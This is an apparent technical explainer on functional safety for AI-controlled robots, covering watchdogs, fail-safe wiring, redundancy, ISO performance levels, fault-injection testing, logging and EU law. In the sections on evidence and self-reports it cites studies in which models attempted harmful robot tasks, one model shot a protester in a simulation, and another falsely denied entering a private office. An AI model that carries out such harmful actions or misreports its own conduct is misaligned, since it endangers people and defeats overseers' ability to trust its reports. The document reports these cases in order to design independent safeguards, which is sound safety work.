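| A wire breaks | The arm keeps moving | The arm stops |
| The network loses the messages | The arm keeps moving | The arm stops |
| The monitor's output sticks at "move" | The arm keeps moving | The arm keeps moving |

The last row shows why permission should be a changing signal. A wire may carry a steady 24 volts only because it is touching another live wire. Many safety controllers therefore periodically switch their outputs off for a fraction of a millisecond and check that the voltage falls.

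The enabling switch on a robot's handheld control panel applies the same rule to a person. The robot moves only while the operator holds the switch in its middle position, and stops if the operator lets go or clenches it in alarm.

Permission can also be sent by radio. *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots* (Ding, Cui and colleagues, 2026) describes a Siemens test cell for a Unitree G1 humanoid. A light curtain and an emergency stop button send signals to a safety controller, which communicates with the robot through PROFIsafe, a protocol for safety messages. PROFIsafe uses sequence numbers, a checksum and a time limit so that the receiver can reject repeated, corrupted or late messages. If the link fails, the robot is designed to stand still while keeping its balance.

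### Setting a watchdog

A watchdog is a timer that triggers a stop unless another component keeps resetting it. Suppose the pressing arm's monitor sends permission every 10 ms, and the motor controller's watchdog expires after 35 ms without a message, so three missing messages in a row stop the arm. If one message in 1,000 goes missing at random, this will happen about once in 116 days of continuous operation. With a 25 ms timeout, two missing messages would be enough, and the arm would stop needlessly about every 2.8 hours. Radio interference tends to block several messages in a row, so the real rates could be much higher.

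The timeout also uses up part of the time to harm. If the force reading froze and the monitor simply stopped sending permission, the timestamp check would take 16 ms, the watchdog up to 35 ms and braking 100 ms. The arm could therefore take up to 151 ms to stop, with about 20 N of force. That force is safe for a hand, but the stopping time exceeds the 130 ms deadline in the arm's specification.

The monitor should therefore also send an explicit stop, which takes 10 ms to arrive and brings the arm to rest after 126 ms. The watchdog is for cases where the monitor cannot send anything.

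If a separate timer routine resets the watchdog, that routine may keep running after the fault checks have frozen, and the arm will continue to receive permission to move. The program should instead send the reset at the end of each complete round of checks. Some watchdogs also treat an early reset as a fault, because a program that skips its checks finishes too soon.

### Wiring that stops the robot when it breaks

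De-energise-to-stop wiring applies the permission rule to electrical current. In a simple circuit, current flows through the closed contacts of the emergency stop button and the monitor's output, and holds closed a contactor, a heavy electrically operated switch on the motors' power supply. A spring opens the contactor if someone presses the button, a wire breaks or the supply fails. An arm's spring-loaded brakes work the same way.

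An energise-to-stop circuit needs current to trip the contactor. If a wire in that circuit breaks, the break has no effect until someone presses the stop button and the robot fails to stop.

Even a de-energise-to-stop circuit can fail dangerously if the contactor's contacts weld together. Designers put two contactors in series so that either can cut the power. An extra contact on each shows whether it has opened, and the safety controller keeps the robot from restarting if one has not. Without that check, the first weld could go unnoticed for years, and a second would leave the robot without a working stop.

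### What two channels can share

The pressing arm could have two separate channels for limiting force:

- force sensor → safety controller A → contactor A
- motor current → safety controller B → contactor B

Either channel can stop the arm alone. Suppose each has a probability *p* of being broken when the arm needs it, and a fraction β of those failures affects both channels. The probability that neither works is roughly

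β*p* + ((1 − β)*p*)²

With *p* at 1 in 1,000 and no shared causes, both channels fail together once in a million times. With β at 10%, which Ding and colleagues describe as a conservative value for the redundant parts of a safety chain, they fail together about once in 10,000 times. Shared causes then account for over 99% of the risk that both fail, so separating the channels further reduces that risk more than making each one slightly more reliable.

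| Shared part | Example fault | Effect on both channels | Possible remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor | The force reading freezes at 4 N | Both compare 4 N with the limit and permit motion | Use motor current in one channel |
| Processor | The operating system hangs | Neither check runs | Use separate processors |
| Clock | The clock stops | Old readings never appear to age, and the watchdog never expires | Give the watchdog its own clock |
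| Power supply | The voltage surges | Both output switches may fail in the closed position | Use separate supplies with surge protection |

De-energise-to-stop wiring stops the robot when power is lost completely. Surges and partial voltage drops are harder to handle because the electronics may keep running incorrectly.

Two channels can also share a design error. If both run the same program, they will mishandle the same unusual inputs, even on separate processors. The redesigned 737 MAX software similarly relies on its two angle-of-attack sensors being independent of each other.

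A stop function can easily end up sharing hardware with the policy. In the Siemens humanoid, the program that receives the stop message runs on the same onboard computer as the policy that keeps the robot balanced. That computer is not safety-rated, and if it crashed, the robot could lose the ability both to receive a stop message and to stand still.

### What performance level d and category 3 demand

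ISO 13849, the standard for safety-related control systems on machinery, grades each safety function from performance level a to e, with e the most reliable. The grade covers the entire chain from sensor to motor power. At level d, the average rate of dangerous failures must be below one per million hours, or one in about 114 years of continuous running. A dangerous failure is one that would stop the function from working when needed, so harm also requires something else to go wrong. At a rate just inside the limit, a fleet of 1,000 robots running continuously would have almost nine such failures a year.

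The category describes how the parts are arranged. Category 3 requires that:

- no single fault disables the safety function
- the system detects a single fault by the next time the function is needed, where this is reasonably practicable
- the system detects at least 60% of dangerous failures by itself, on average
- the design scores at least 65 out of 100 on a checklist of measures against common causes.

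Several undetected faults together may still disable a category 3 function. Category 4 is stricter about such accumulations.

If the pressing arm's stop relied on one force sensor, it would normally not meet category 3, even with two controllers and two contactors, because one frozen reading would defeat it. Using motor current in the second channel could solve that problem.

The checklist requires less protection against design errors. In the 2015 edition, using different technologies or designs in the two channels earns 20 points, so a design with identical channels could still score 80 and pass.

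Ding and colleagues cite a Siemens emergency stop as a reference example for the calculation. Its detection and evaluation parts together have about six dangerous failures per billion hours, and two contactors then cut the power. The humanoid would fall without power, so it uses a controlled halt instead of contactors. Nobody has established a failure rate for that halt, so the complete stop function has no performance level, however good the light curtain and safety controller are.

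The 2011 edition of ISO 10218, the industrial robot standard, required safety functions to meet level d and category 3 by default. In the 2025 edition, the requirement depends on the robot's class. According to Hartmann and colleagues, safety functions on the more powerful Class II robots need level d, or SIL 2 on the equivalent scale of safety integrity levels, while those on the weak, slow Class I robots need only level b or SIL 1. Level b allows up to ten dangerous failures per million hours.

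The 2025 edition also defines monitored standstill and software limits, and refers to a separate standard for wireless control. This edition excludes consumer robots and service robots that interact with the public, so a company building a home robot can use its methods but cannot claim that it covers the product.

A performance level measures how reliably a function works, not whether it is the right function. An arm's speed limit could meet performance level d and still be far too high for a shared workspace.

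### Three levels in an engine controller

Carmakers faced a similar problem when they replaced the cable between the accelerator pedal and the engine with electronics. A software fault could now open the throttle while the driver's foot was off the pedal. A group of German carmakers agreed on a common three-level monitoring design called E-Gas.

| Level | Engine | Equivalent for the pressing arm |
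|---|---|---|
| 1. Function | Reads the pedal and controls the throttle, fuel and ignition | The policy and controller press the bearing |
| 2. Function monitoring | Calculates the permissible torque separately, compares it with the actual torque and can cut the output | A separate program compares force and speed with their limits and can cut motor power |
| 3. Computer monitoring | A separate module tests the main computer and can cut the output | A small second processor tests the arm's computer and can cut motor power |

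The output stage is the electronics that drive current into the throttle motor. When a monitor disables the output stage, springs return the throttle to a nearly closed position that leaves enough power to drive slowly.

Levels 1 and 2 run on the same processor, so one fault could disable both. The separate module therefore sends the main computer test questions. To answer each one, the computer has to run parts of the monitoring code and return the right value within a set time. Wrong or late answers raise an error counter, and when the counter reaches its limit, the module disables the output stage. The main computer also tests the module by occasionally giving a wrong answer on purpose and checking that the counter rises.

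The monitoring program can be much simpler than the engine control program because it calculates only an upper limit on torque. Similarly, the pressing arm's second level needs a limit on force but no method for seating a bearing.

E-Gas uses the position of the pedal as a clear reference for how much torque is permissible. Two sensors measure that position, so a fault in one shows up as a disagreement between them. But if the driver presses the accelerator instead of the brake, all three levels will accept the resulting torque. The target force provides a similar reference for the bearing job. A robot told to clear a table has no such reference, because no simple formula turns that instruction into a set of permissible movements.

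### NVIDIA's Halos for Robotics

Putting an independent monitor beside a large learned policy usually means adding hardware. *Inside NVIDIA Halos for Robotics* (NVIDIA, June 2026) describes a product that combines the two. Its IGX Thor computer runs the robot's AI on the main processors and has a "safety island" with its own processor, power, clocks, inputs and outputs. Reports of hardware errors go to the island and to a separate safety microcontroller. In one configuration, the software also divides the main computer into two isolated parts, one running Linux for AI and the other running QNX, an operating system long used in certified safety systems.

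The safety island addresses three of the four shared parts in the earlier table: the processor, the clock and the power supply. The Linux and QNX parts are separate in software but run on the same computer, so they depend more on shared hardware. Sensors are the robot builder's responsibility. If the policy and the safety program use the same camera, a frozen image can still mislead both.

This account comes from NVIDIA itself, which describes the island as "SIL 3 capable", meaning it can form part of a system at that level. A robot containing it still needs its own assessment. NVIDIA cites assessments by the inspection companies TÜV SÜD and TÜV Rheinland, but the announcement gives no stopping times for a complete robot. At launch, both software configurations were in early access, and the robotics middleware was not yet available for safety applications. Agility, which makes the humanoid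 Digit, is building the platform into its system for detecting people.

### Three views on where safety belongs

Some engineers think certified stops and limits on force and speed are enough for physical safety. These functions work the same way whether the policy is making errors, badly trained or under an attacker's control, and engineers can calculate their failure rates without understanding the neural network. A 50 N motor limit holds for every command the policy could issue. Each additional safety layer can also break or stop the robot unnecessarily.

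The survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) agrees that VLAs in factories must work within certified safety mechanisms and emergency stops. It also warns about systems that perceive a hazard but fail to plan around it.

That warning supports a second view, that something independent should also check each action. A force limit does not account for a motion's purpose, so it cannot reject a gentle motion that is wrong. In an essay announcing a robot safety lab called Convergent Robotics, Alt, Burns-Mill and Nelson argue that existing standards cover only immediate harm on impact. They give the example of a robot handing a knife to a toddler, which it could do slowly and with very little force.

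*LLM-Guided Safety Agent for Edge Robotics with an ISO-Compliant Perception-Compute-Control Architecture* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes one way to build such a check. A language model translates written safety regulations into rules that a computer can evaluate while the robot works. The rules still depend on AI perception to identify what is in front of the robot.

A third view is that safety should come from training the policy. Handing a knife to an adult cook is normal but handing one to a toddler is dangerous, and a list of rules will never cover every difference like this. A checker that could judge all scenes would need to interpret them as well as the policy does, so it would be another large model with many of the same weaknesses.

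### What evidence separates the three views

A robot can cause harm without exceeding its force and speed limits, which is a reason not to rely on certified functions alone. Tom's Hardware's *AI-controlled robot arms attempted harmful tasks 97% of the time* reports some evidence from a test called RoboHarm, in which the company Robocurve asked three models to carry out five dangerous tasks with a pair of real arms. One task was to pour from containers labelled bleach and ammonia into the same cup, which needs no unusual force or speed but produces toxic gas if the labels are accurate.

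RoboHarm also shows that trained restraint can be uneven. Claude Fable 5.1 refused all 20 requests to stab a baby doll but none of its 80 other requests. GPT-6 Astra refused two requests, neither involving the doll. The doll task was the only one with a violent instruction or a human-like target, so the results do not show which prompted Fable's refusals.

*We Gave Five AIs a Robot, a Package and a Gun* (Kezin, hronir and Chua, 2026) found large differences between models in a simulated delivery job. GPT-5.6 shot a protester who was blocking the way in 21 of 30 runs, while three other models never shot anyone. Training can evidently produce restraint, but a buyer cannot assume that a capable model has it. Restraint can also make a robot less useful. Alt and colleagues note that making models reason about safety improved their safety on IS-Bench, a safety benchmark, but substantially reduced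 their capability.

How much an independent check helps depends on whether it makes different mistakes from the policy. Suppose a policy proposes a harmful action in 2% of episodes, and a gate misses 5% of harmful actions. If the errors are independent, a harmful action gets through in 0.1% of episodes. If the gate uses the same camera and misses half of the policy's harmful actions, the figure is 1%. Developers therefore need to test the gate on the policy's actual failures. They should also repeat the test with a frozen camera, because Suh and colleagues' results show how badly a policy can behave with one.

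No study described here has directly compared these forms of protection by running the same tasks with each one alone and then in combination, and counting injuries, damage and false stops. The evidence favours certified functions to protect against crushing and impact, together with independent checks for hazards that someone can specify in advance, such as a knife near a child. Training is worthwhile for situations nobody specified, but it has no known failure rate to use in a safety calculation.

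### Why a policy's own report isn't enough

Even a capable policy may not report its own mistakes. *Helpful, Honest, and Harmless Robots* (Bhamidipaty, Robson and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic's fellows programme, describes a scenario in which Claude Fable 5.1 controlled a simulated robot that entered a private office. In 62 of 100 simulations, the model denied entering the office despite knowing or suspecting that it had. The researchers designed their scenarios to bring out failures, so 62% is not an estimate of how often this would happen in normal use.

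The policy's own reports still cannot be the only alarm. A policy with a frozen sensor may report no fault because its inputs look normal, and the office case shows that a report can also be false when the model has evidence of the problem. In either case, an alarm that depends on the policy's report would not go off. A door sensor or an independent record of the robot's position would have shown the entry regardless of what the model reported.

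### Whether a learned component may stop the robot

An asymmetric rule lets a robot benefit from learned monitors without relying on them. A learned component may request a stop, but it may never cancel one or prevent one. If *A* and *B* are the permissions from the two certified channels and *L* is the learned monitor's permission, then

motion allowed = *A* and *B* and *L*

If the learned monitor wrongly permits motion, *A* and *B* can still stop the arm without it. If it wrongly withholds permission, the result is a false stop. Ding and colleagues similarly exclude their humanoid's laser-based obstacle stop from the safety calculation because they have not established its reliability or independence.

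The rule's main drawback is lost work. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026) point out in *What “Safe Robot” Means* that a robot making 10,000 movements a day and getting 99% of them right still makes 100 mistakes. A learned monitor that wrongly stopped 1% of those movements would cause 100 false stops a day. If each lasted a minute, the robot would lose an hour and 40 minutes of work. To cause only one false stop a day, the monitor would have to correctly allow 99.99% of harmless movements. Using several monitors makes this harder because each adds its own false stops.

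Where cutting the power would be dangerous, the learned component's request should start the approved fallback instead, for example through a Simplex switch.

A designer can break this independence without noticing. Suppose a robot normally slows to 250 mm/s near a walkway but speeds up when a neural network finds the walkway empty. The higher speed now depends on the network's output, and if the network misses a person, the robot will move too fast. Raising the certified speed limit on the assumption that the network will detect anyone nearby creates the same dependence. In both cases the network has become part of the safety function and needs the evidence that such a function requires.

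Huang and colleagues are working towards that evidence. Their prototype runs perception, decisions and control in parallel on two processor boards. They present it as a path towards category 3 and performance level d, but it has not been certified at that level. Two boards can protect against a hardware fault in one of them, but if both run the same neural network, they may both fail to recognise the same crouching person. The category 3 requirement was written to address faults in parts, and a network can miss someone even when every part is working.

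ISO/IEC TS 22440, a technical specification on functional safety and AI, is meant to help with this problem. NVIDIA, which says it convenes the work, was still calling it "an emerging standard" in June 2026. An earlier technical report, ISO/IEC TR 5469, sorts AI technology into three classes: technology that can meet existing safety standards, technology that needs additional methods, and technology for which no adequate methods are known. A large network that recognises people in any posture and lighting is hard to place in the first class. Until there is an accepted way to assess it, a manufacturer can let the network request stops, but the certified channels have to meet the required performance level without it.

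## Testing the stop, keeping records and meeting legal duties

The pressing arm's 130 ms stopping time is a calculated figure that needs to be tested through fault injection, which means causing the fault on the finished robot and measuring what happens. The test can expose problems that the calculation left out, such as old commands remaining in the queue after a stop.

### Setting up the test

The arm presses on a dummy fitted with a spring and a force gauge, never on a person. A test for a trapped hand uses the 75 N/mm spring that DGUV specifies. Because the stop being tested may fail, a mechanical end stop limits the arm's travel and everyone stays out of reach. The engineer also has an emergency stop that shares nothing with the system under test.

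The force gauge needs its own recorder, because if the robot's computer hung, it would lose the measurements as well as fail to stop the robot. Both recorders receive an electrical pulse when the fault occurs, so the engineer can line up their clocks. The force against the hand spring rises by 0.75 N per millisecond, so 1,000 measurements a second are enough.

The engineer should create the fault as close to the sensor as possible, because setting the monitor's alarm by hand would not test whether the monitor can detect the fault.

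| Fault | How to cause it | What it tests |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen | Repeat the last reading, first with its old timestamp, then with new ones | The timestamp check, then the stuck-value test |
| Missing | Unplug the sensor | The heartbeat, and the controller's response to having no value |
| Delayed | Hold every reading back by 10, 50 and 100 ms | The timestamp check on both sides of its 15 ms threshold |
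| Biased | Subtract 5 N, then 40 N | The zero check between parts, then the motor-current comparison |
| Noisy | Add random errors of up to 5 N | The rate limit, and how often noise causes a false stop |

Testers should inject each fault while the robot is approaching, while it is pressing and while it is opening the gripper. For example, a sensor that reads 40 N too low makes the force controller approach at 50 mm/s instead of 10 mm/s, so the same fault is more dangerous before contact than after. Testers should also randomize the timing of each fault, because more commands are waiting in the queue just after a new action chunk arrives.

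An arm can pass some fault tests without a working monitor. For example, if the force reading freezes at the 10 N target, the arm stands still anyway. The engineer should therefore run each fault at low speed with the stop disconnected, to confirm that the fault produces a dangerous force. The test should also include strokes without faults, to count false stops.

For each trial, the engineer records how long after the fault the system detects it, the first changed command reaches the motors, and the arm stops. The engineer also uses the gauge to measure the peak force and the force that remains after the fallback finishes. The engineer should keep recording for several seconds after the arm stops, because a late action chunk could start it moving again.

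### A robot that detects the fault and still fails

The values below are illustrative. The force reading freezes at zero just before the arm touches the hand dummy, with five commands left in the queue. The robot executes 20 commands a second.

| Measure | Requirement | First test | After the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fault to detection | 20 ms or less | 16 ms (pass) | 16 ms (pass) |
| Fault to changed command | 30 ms or less | 276 ms (fail) | 26 ms (pass) |
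| Fault to standstill | 130 ms or less | 376 ms (fail) | 126 ms (pass) |
| Peak force | Below 140 N | 245 N (fail) | 57 N (pass) |
| Force left after backing off 1 mm | 0 N | 170 N (fail) | 0 N (pass) |

In the first test, the monitor sent its signal on time, but this only blocked new chunks. The controller carried out the five commands still in the queue, which took another 250 ms. The fix was to empty the queue.

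The late stop also made the fallback ineffective. If the stop had come on time, the spring would have compressed by less than 0.8 mm, and backing off 1 mm would have freed the hand. By the time the force reached 245 N, the spring had compressed by almost 3.3 mm, so backing off 1 mm left most of the force on the hand.

In both tests, the monitor's log would show that the fault was detected after 16 ms and the stop signal was delivered 10 ms later. Only the force gauge and motion data show the failure.

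### Disabling parts of the safety system

The engineer then repeats the faults with something else broken as well.

| Condition | What should happen | A likely way to fail |
|---|---|---|
| Monitor killed or suspended | The watchdog stops the arm | A separate timer routine keeps renewing permission to move |
| Network cut | The onboard stop works as before, and the robot stops when its commands are too old | The stop signal depends on the same network |
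| Log disk full | The stop works as before | The monitor crashes while writing the log, before it sends the stop |

Suspending the monitor differs from killing it, because a suspended program still exists and another program may wrongly treat it as healthy.

If the engineer freezes the force reading and kills the monitor at the same moment, the watchdog takes up to 35 ms to expire and the brakes take another 100 ms. The worst-case total of 135 ms misses the arm's deadline by 5 ms. The peak force on the hand dummy would be about 64 N, well below the limit, so a sensible specification would give this double fault its own deadline.

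A full disk can prevent a stop, because some programs write the log entry before they send the stop command. If the write fails and the program does not handle the error, it never sends the command. The monitor should send the command first and leave the logging to a separate program. Once the arm is at rest, the controller can block further strokes until there is room for new records.

### How many clean stops support a claim

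Suppose the stop fails with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of *n* clean stops in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate still reasonably compatible with a clean record, set that chance to 5%:

(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05,  so  *p* ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. The result is a 95% upper bound on the failure rate.

| Clean stops, no failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
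|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

For small *n* the shortcut is slightly too cautious, giving 30% for ten trials instead of 26%.

One failure in 300 trials raises the bound to about 1.6%. If engineers find the cause and repair it, the count starts again, because the earlier successful stops came from a different system.

Five faults, three phases and four conditions (normal, monitor killed, network cut and disk full) make 60 combinations. Testing each one 300 times would take 18,000 trials, or 300 hours at one minute per trial. Testing each one five times would take 300 trials, but even if the robot stopped every time, the results would support the 1% claim only for that mixture of faults. For any single combination, five successful stops out of five are compatible with a failure rate of up to 45%.

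A reasonable compromise is to run 300 trials of the most dangerous combination and a few of each of the others. Design mistakes such as the full queue usually show up within a few trials, but detecting occasional failures such as a late message takes many.

Whether a 1% failure rate is good enough depends on how often the stop has to work. If 100 arms each have one force-sensor failure a year, a stop that fails 1% of the time would allow about one uncontrolled press a year across all of them.

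These tests can't establish performance level d, which allows less than one dangerous failure per million hours. By the same formula, a single robot would have to run for three million hours, or about 342 years, without a failure. Engineers have to calculate such low rates from the reliability of the parts. The tests check the assumptions behind that calculation, including those about the software, the wiring and the stopping time.

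### Why task success and detection accuracy are not enough

Developers usually report how often a robot completes its task or how often a monitor recognises a failure. *Safe Embodied AI for Long-horizon Tasks* (Kim, Park and colleagues, June 2026), a survey of robot manipulation, argues that these results are easy to mistake for evidence of safety. It counts reliability or robustness as safety evidence only when it is explicitly linked to reducing a hazard, avoiding an unsafe state or keeping a failure from spreading.

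Task success is not tied to safety in that way, because a robot can behave dangerously and still finish. An arm that squeezes someone's hand, backs off and then seats the bearing has completed its task. A robot can also fail every task without hurting anyone, for example by never moving.

Detection accuracy measures only the first part of the response. Cao and colleagues' monitor had the same detection rate whether or not it could apply the brakes. The arm with the full queue would also have had a perfect detection score.

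Kim and colleagues sort the support for safety claims into formal guarantees, statistical evidence and empirical evidence. A safety filter can have a formal guarantee, as long as its assumptions hold. The 300 clean stops are statistical evidence. A few successful demonstrations are empirical evidence, but we can learn little about rare failures from them.

The survey covers papers up to April 2026 and finds weak formal support for long tasks with a lot of contact. It also finds evaluation fragmented, with different studies measuring plan screening, safe task completion, detection, recovery or contact quality. Improving one of these does not make the whole robot safe. A developer can avoid some of that fragmentation by reporting, for the same trials, the share that stayed below the force limit, the share that completed the task and the number of false stops.

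### What logs are good for

A log can't stop the arm, but it has four other uses.

The most familiar use of records is reconstructing an accident. The NTSB could describe the Tempe crash to a fraction of a second because the car had recorded what its software detected and planned. People's accounts are less complete. For example, the Lion Air crew who flew the plane the evening before it crashed did not report that they had used the cutoff switches.

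Technicians can also use logs to catch a fault early. Suppose the pressing arm's zero check drifts by 0.5 N a month. No single reading looks alarming, but the error will reach 5 N in ten months, and a technician who spots the trend can replace the sensor before then. Similarly, a growing number of missed messages may mean a cable is working loose.

A third use is tuning thresholds. A 0.1% limit on false alarms requires recordings of 999 successful runs, which a robot doing 500 runs a day can collect in about two days. Before letting a proposed threshold stop the robot, an engineer can replay the recordings to find out how often it would have done so.

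Stopped runs are harder to learn from because nobody knows how they would have ended. If a technician inspects the robot after each stop and records whether there was a fault, the engineer can separate many false stops from justified ones.

Finally, logs can show that a stop worked, provided they contain what the robot did as well as what the monitor requested. An entry for one intervention might contain:

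| Item | Illustrative entry for the pressing arm |
|---|---|
| Proposed command | Advance at 10 mm/s (request 4181, command 6 of 10) |
| Executed command | Stop, back off 1 mm, apply brakes; measured joint positions attached |
| Reason | Force reading older than 15 ms |
| Evidence | Last reading 0 N and its timestamp; motor currents and camera images from the previous 30 seconds |
| Delays | 16 ms to detection, 10 ms more to the changed command, 100 ms more to standstill |
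| Versions and settings | Policy, monitor, thresholds, tool and payload |
| Reset | Who reset the arm, what they found and which checks the sensor passed |

The log's record of the executed command has to come from the motor controller and the joint sensors. If the monitor writes that entry, it records its own request. In the failed test, the log would then have shown a stop 350 ms before the arm came to rest.

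Camera images take up most of the storage space. Two cameras producing 2 MB a second each would fill about 350 GB a day. The robot can instead keep the last 30 seconds of images in memory and save them when a monitor intervenes, along with images from some ordinary runs for comparison. If power fails before the robot saves the images, they are lost, so a small backup battery for the recorder may be worthwhile.

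### Recording and stopping in the EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, applies its main technical requirements to high-risk systems. Separate articles cover recording, human intervention and resistance to faults.

The European Commission's *Article 12* requires high-risk systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. The logs must help to identify situations in which the system may present a risk, and to monitor it after sale and during use. Article 12 does not require any response to a logged fault, so the arm that logs its dead sensor and keeps pressing could comply with it.

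Article 14, on human oversight, requires that people overseeing the system be able to override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state", according to the copy published by the law firm Mishcon de Reya. This gives a person control authority, and the safe state matters for robots that would fall or drop a load without power. But the stop-button provision sets no time limit, and with the pressing arm, a person could press the button too late.

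The AI Act comes closest to requiring an automatic response in the European Commission's *Article 15*. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Developers may achieve this through redundancy, including "backup or fail-safe plans", but they are not required to use that method. The Act's explanatory text, in the Future of Life Institute's *Recital 75*, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms that let a system safely interrupt its operation when certain anomalies occur.

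### The Machinery Regulation

The EU's Machinery Regulation is more specific about motion. *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (EUR-Lex, 2023) requires that a fault in the hardware or logic of a control system does not lead to a hazardous situation. A robot that logs the fault but keeps moving its arm and crushes someone's hand does not meet this requirement.

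Several of its other requirements match the design choices for the pressing arm:

- Once someone or something has given a stop command, nothing may prevent the machine from stopping.
- Protective devices must remain fully effective or give a stop command, and the failure of one of their components must prevent starting or stop the moving parts.
- Losing power or the network connection must not create a hazard, and no part that the machine is holding may fall.
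- An emergency stop must be a backup for other safeguards and not a substitute for them.

The regulation also requires manufacturers to enable users to test the safety functions, where applicable. Manufacturers must supply any special equipment needed for the tests and, where appropriate, describe the procedures. A buyer can therefore ask how to repeat the frozen-sensor test after changing a tool.

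The regulation separately requires manufacturers to enable a log of safety software versions and of data about interventions, for five years after each software upload. Elsewhere, it uses "intervention" to mean someone altering the hardware or software, so the word probably doesn't refer to a monitor stopping the robot.

If a machine has "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour or logic" and operates with some autonomy, its software-based safety system must also record data about safety-related decisions, and this data must be kept for one year. The sole stated purpose of both records is to show a national authority, on a reasoned request, that the machine complies. A company that wants to predict faults or tune thresholds will probably need broader records of its own.

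Self-evolving machines must also stay within their defined task and movement space, and it must be possible to correct them at all times. A position limit can enforce the movement space, but the task is harder to define for a robot that accepts any written instruction.

The regulation's list of definitions does not include "self-evolving". Most learned models stop changing after deployment, so the term might not cover a VLA with fixed parameters. Cristal Standards (2025), a consultancy, argues for a reading based on what a system can do, regardless of when it learned to do it. Its interpretation has no legal force.

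Whether a learned component ensures a safety function affects who has to assess the robot. The regulation lists components that an outside body must assess, including those that use machine learning, have self-evolving behaviour and ensure a safety function. A learned policy that only does the robot's work, with conventional certified channels to stop the robot, would probably not be on the list. A neural network that decides when the arm may move faster near people could be.

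### What changed in July 2026

Until July 2026, the AI Act listed machinery in Section A of Annex I, which covers product laws that apply alongside the Act's own requirements. The amendment in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) moved the Machinery Regulation to Section B. Articles 12, 14 and 15 therefore no longer apply directly to AI that is high-risk because of its role in a machine.

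The European Commission must add equivalent requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers given by the main law. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), an account by a French occupational-risk organisation, describes the aim as reorganising the obligations without removing them, and adds that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain.

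| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amendment takes effect and machinery moves to Section B |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the older Machinery Directive |
| 2 December 2027 | The AI Act's high-risk requirements apply to uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | They apply to AI in products still in Section A, such as medical devices; the equivalent rules for machinery must apply by this date |

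The Future of Life Institute's *Article 12* gives the last two dates for the logging duty, but the 2028 date does not mean that Article 12 will apply directly to a factory robot. Article 12 could still apply directly if the robot's AI also has a use listed in Annex III, such as evaluating workers' performance.

From January 2027 until the new rules apply, manufacturers must meet the Machinery Regulation's existing requirements, including the one on control-system faults. Machines placed on the market under the old directive before January 2027 may stay on sale. The regulation does not cover machines specially designed for research and temporary use in laboratories, so some experimental robot arms are exempt.

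The delegated acts may not apply to every robot that runs a learned policy. AI in a machine is high-risk under this route only if it meets two conditions. It must be a safety component or the product itself, and the law must require an outside body to assess the product. Under the amended definition, AI whose failure would endanger people counts as a safety component even if its purpose is only to improve performance. The pressing arm's policy could therefore meet the first condition. But if the arm's stop functions use no machine learning, the arm may not need an outside assessment, and its policy would then not be high-risk.

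The requirement that a control-system fault must not create a hazard would apply to the arm either way. The regulation gives no stopping time in milliseconds, so the manufacturer must derive one from its own risk assessment. The force measurements from the dummy are then direct evidence of whether the arm meets it.
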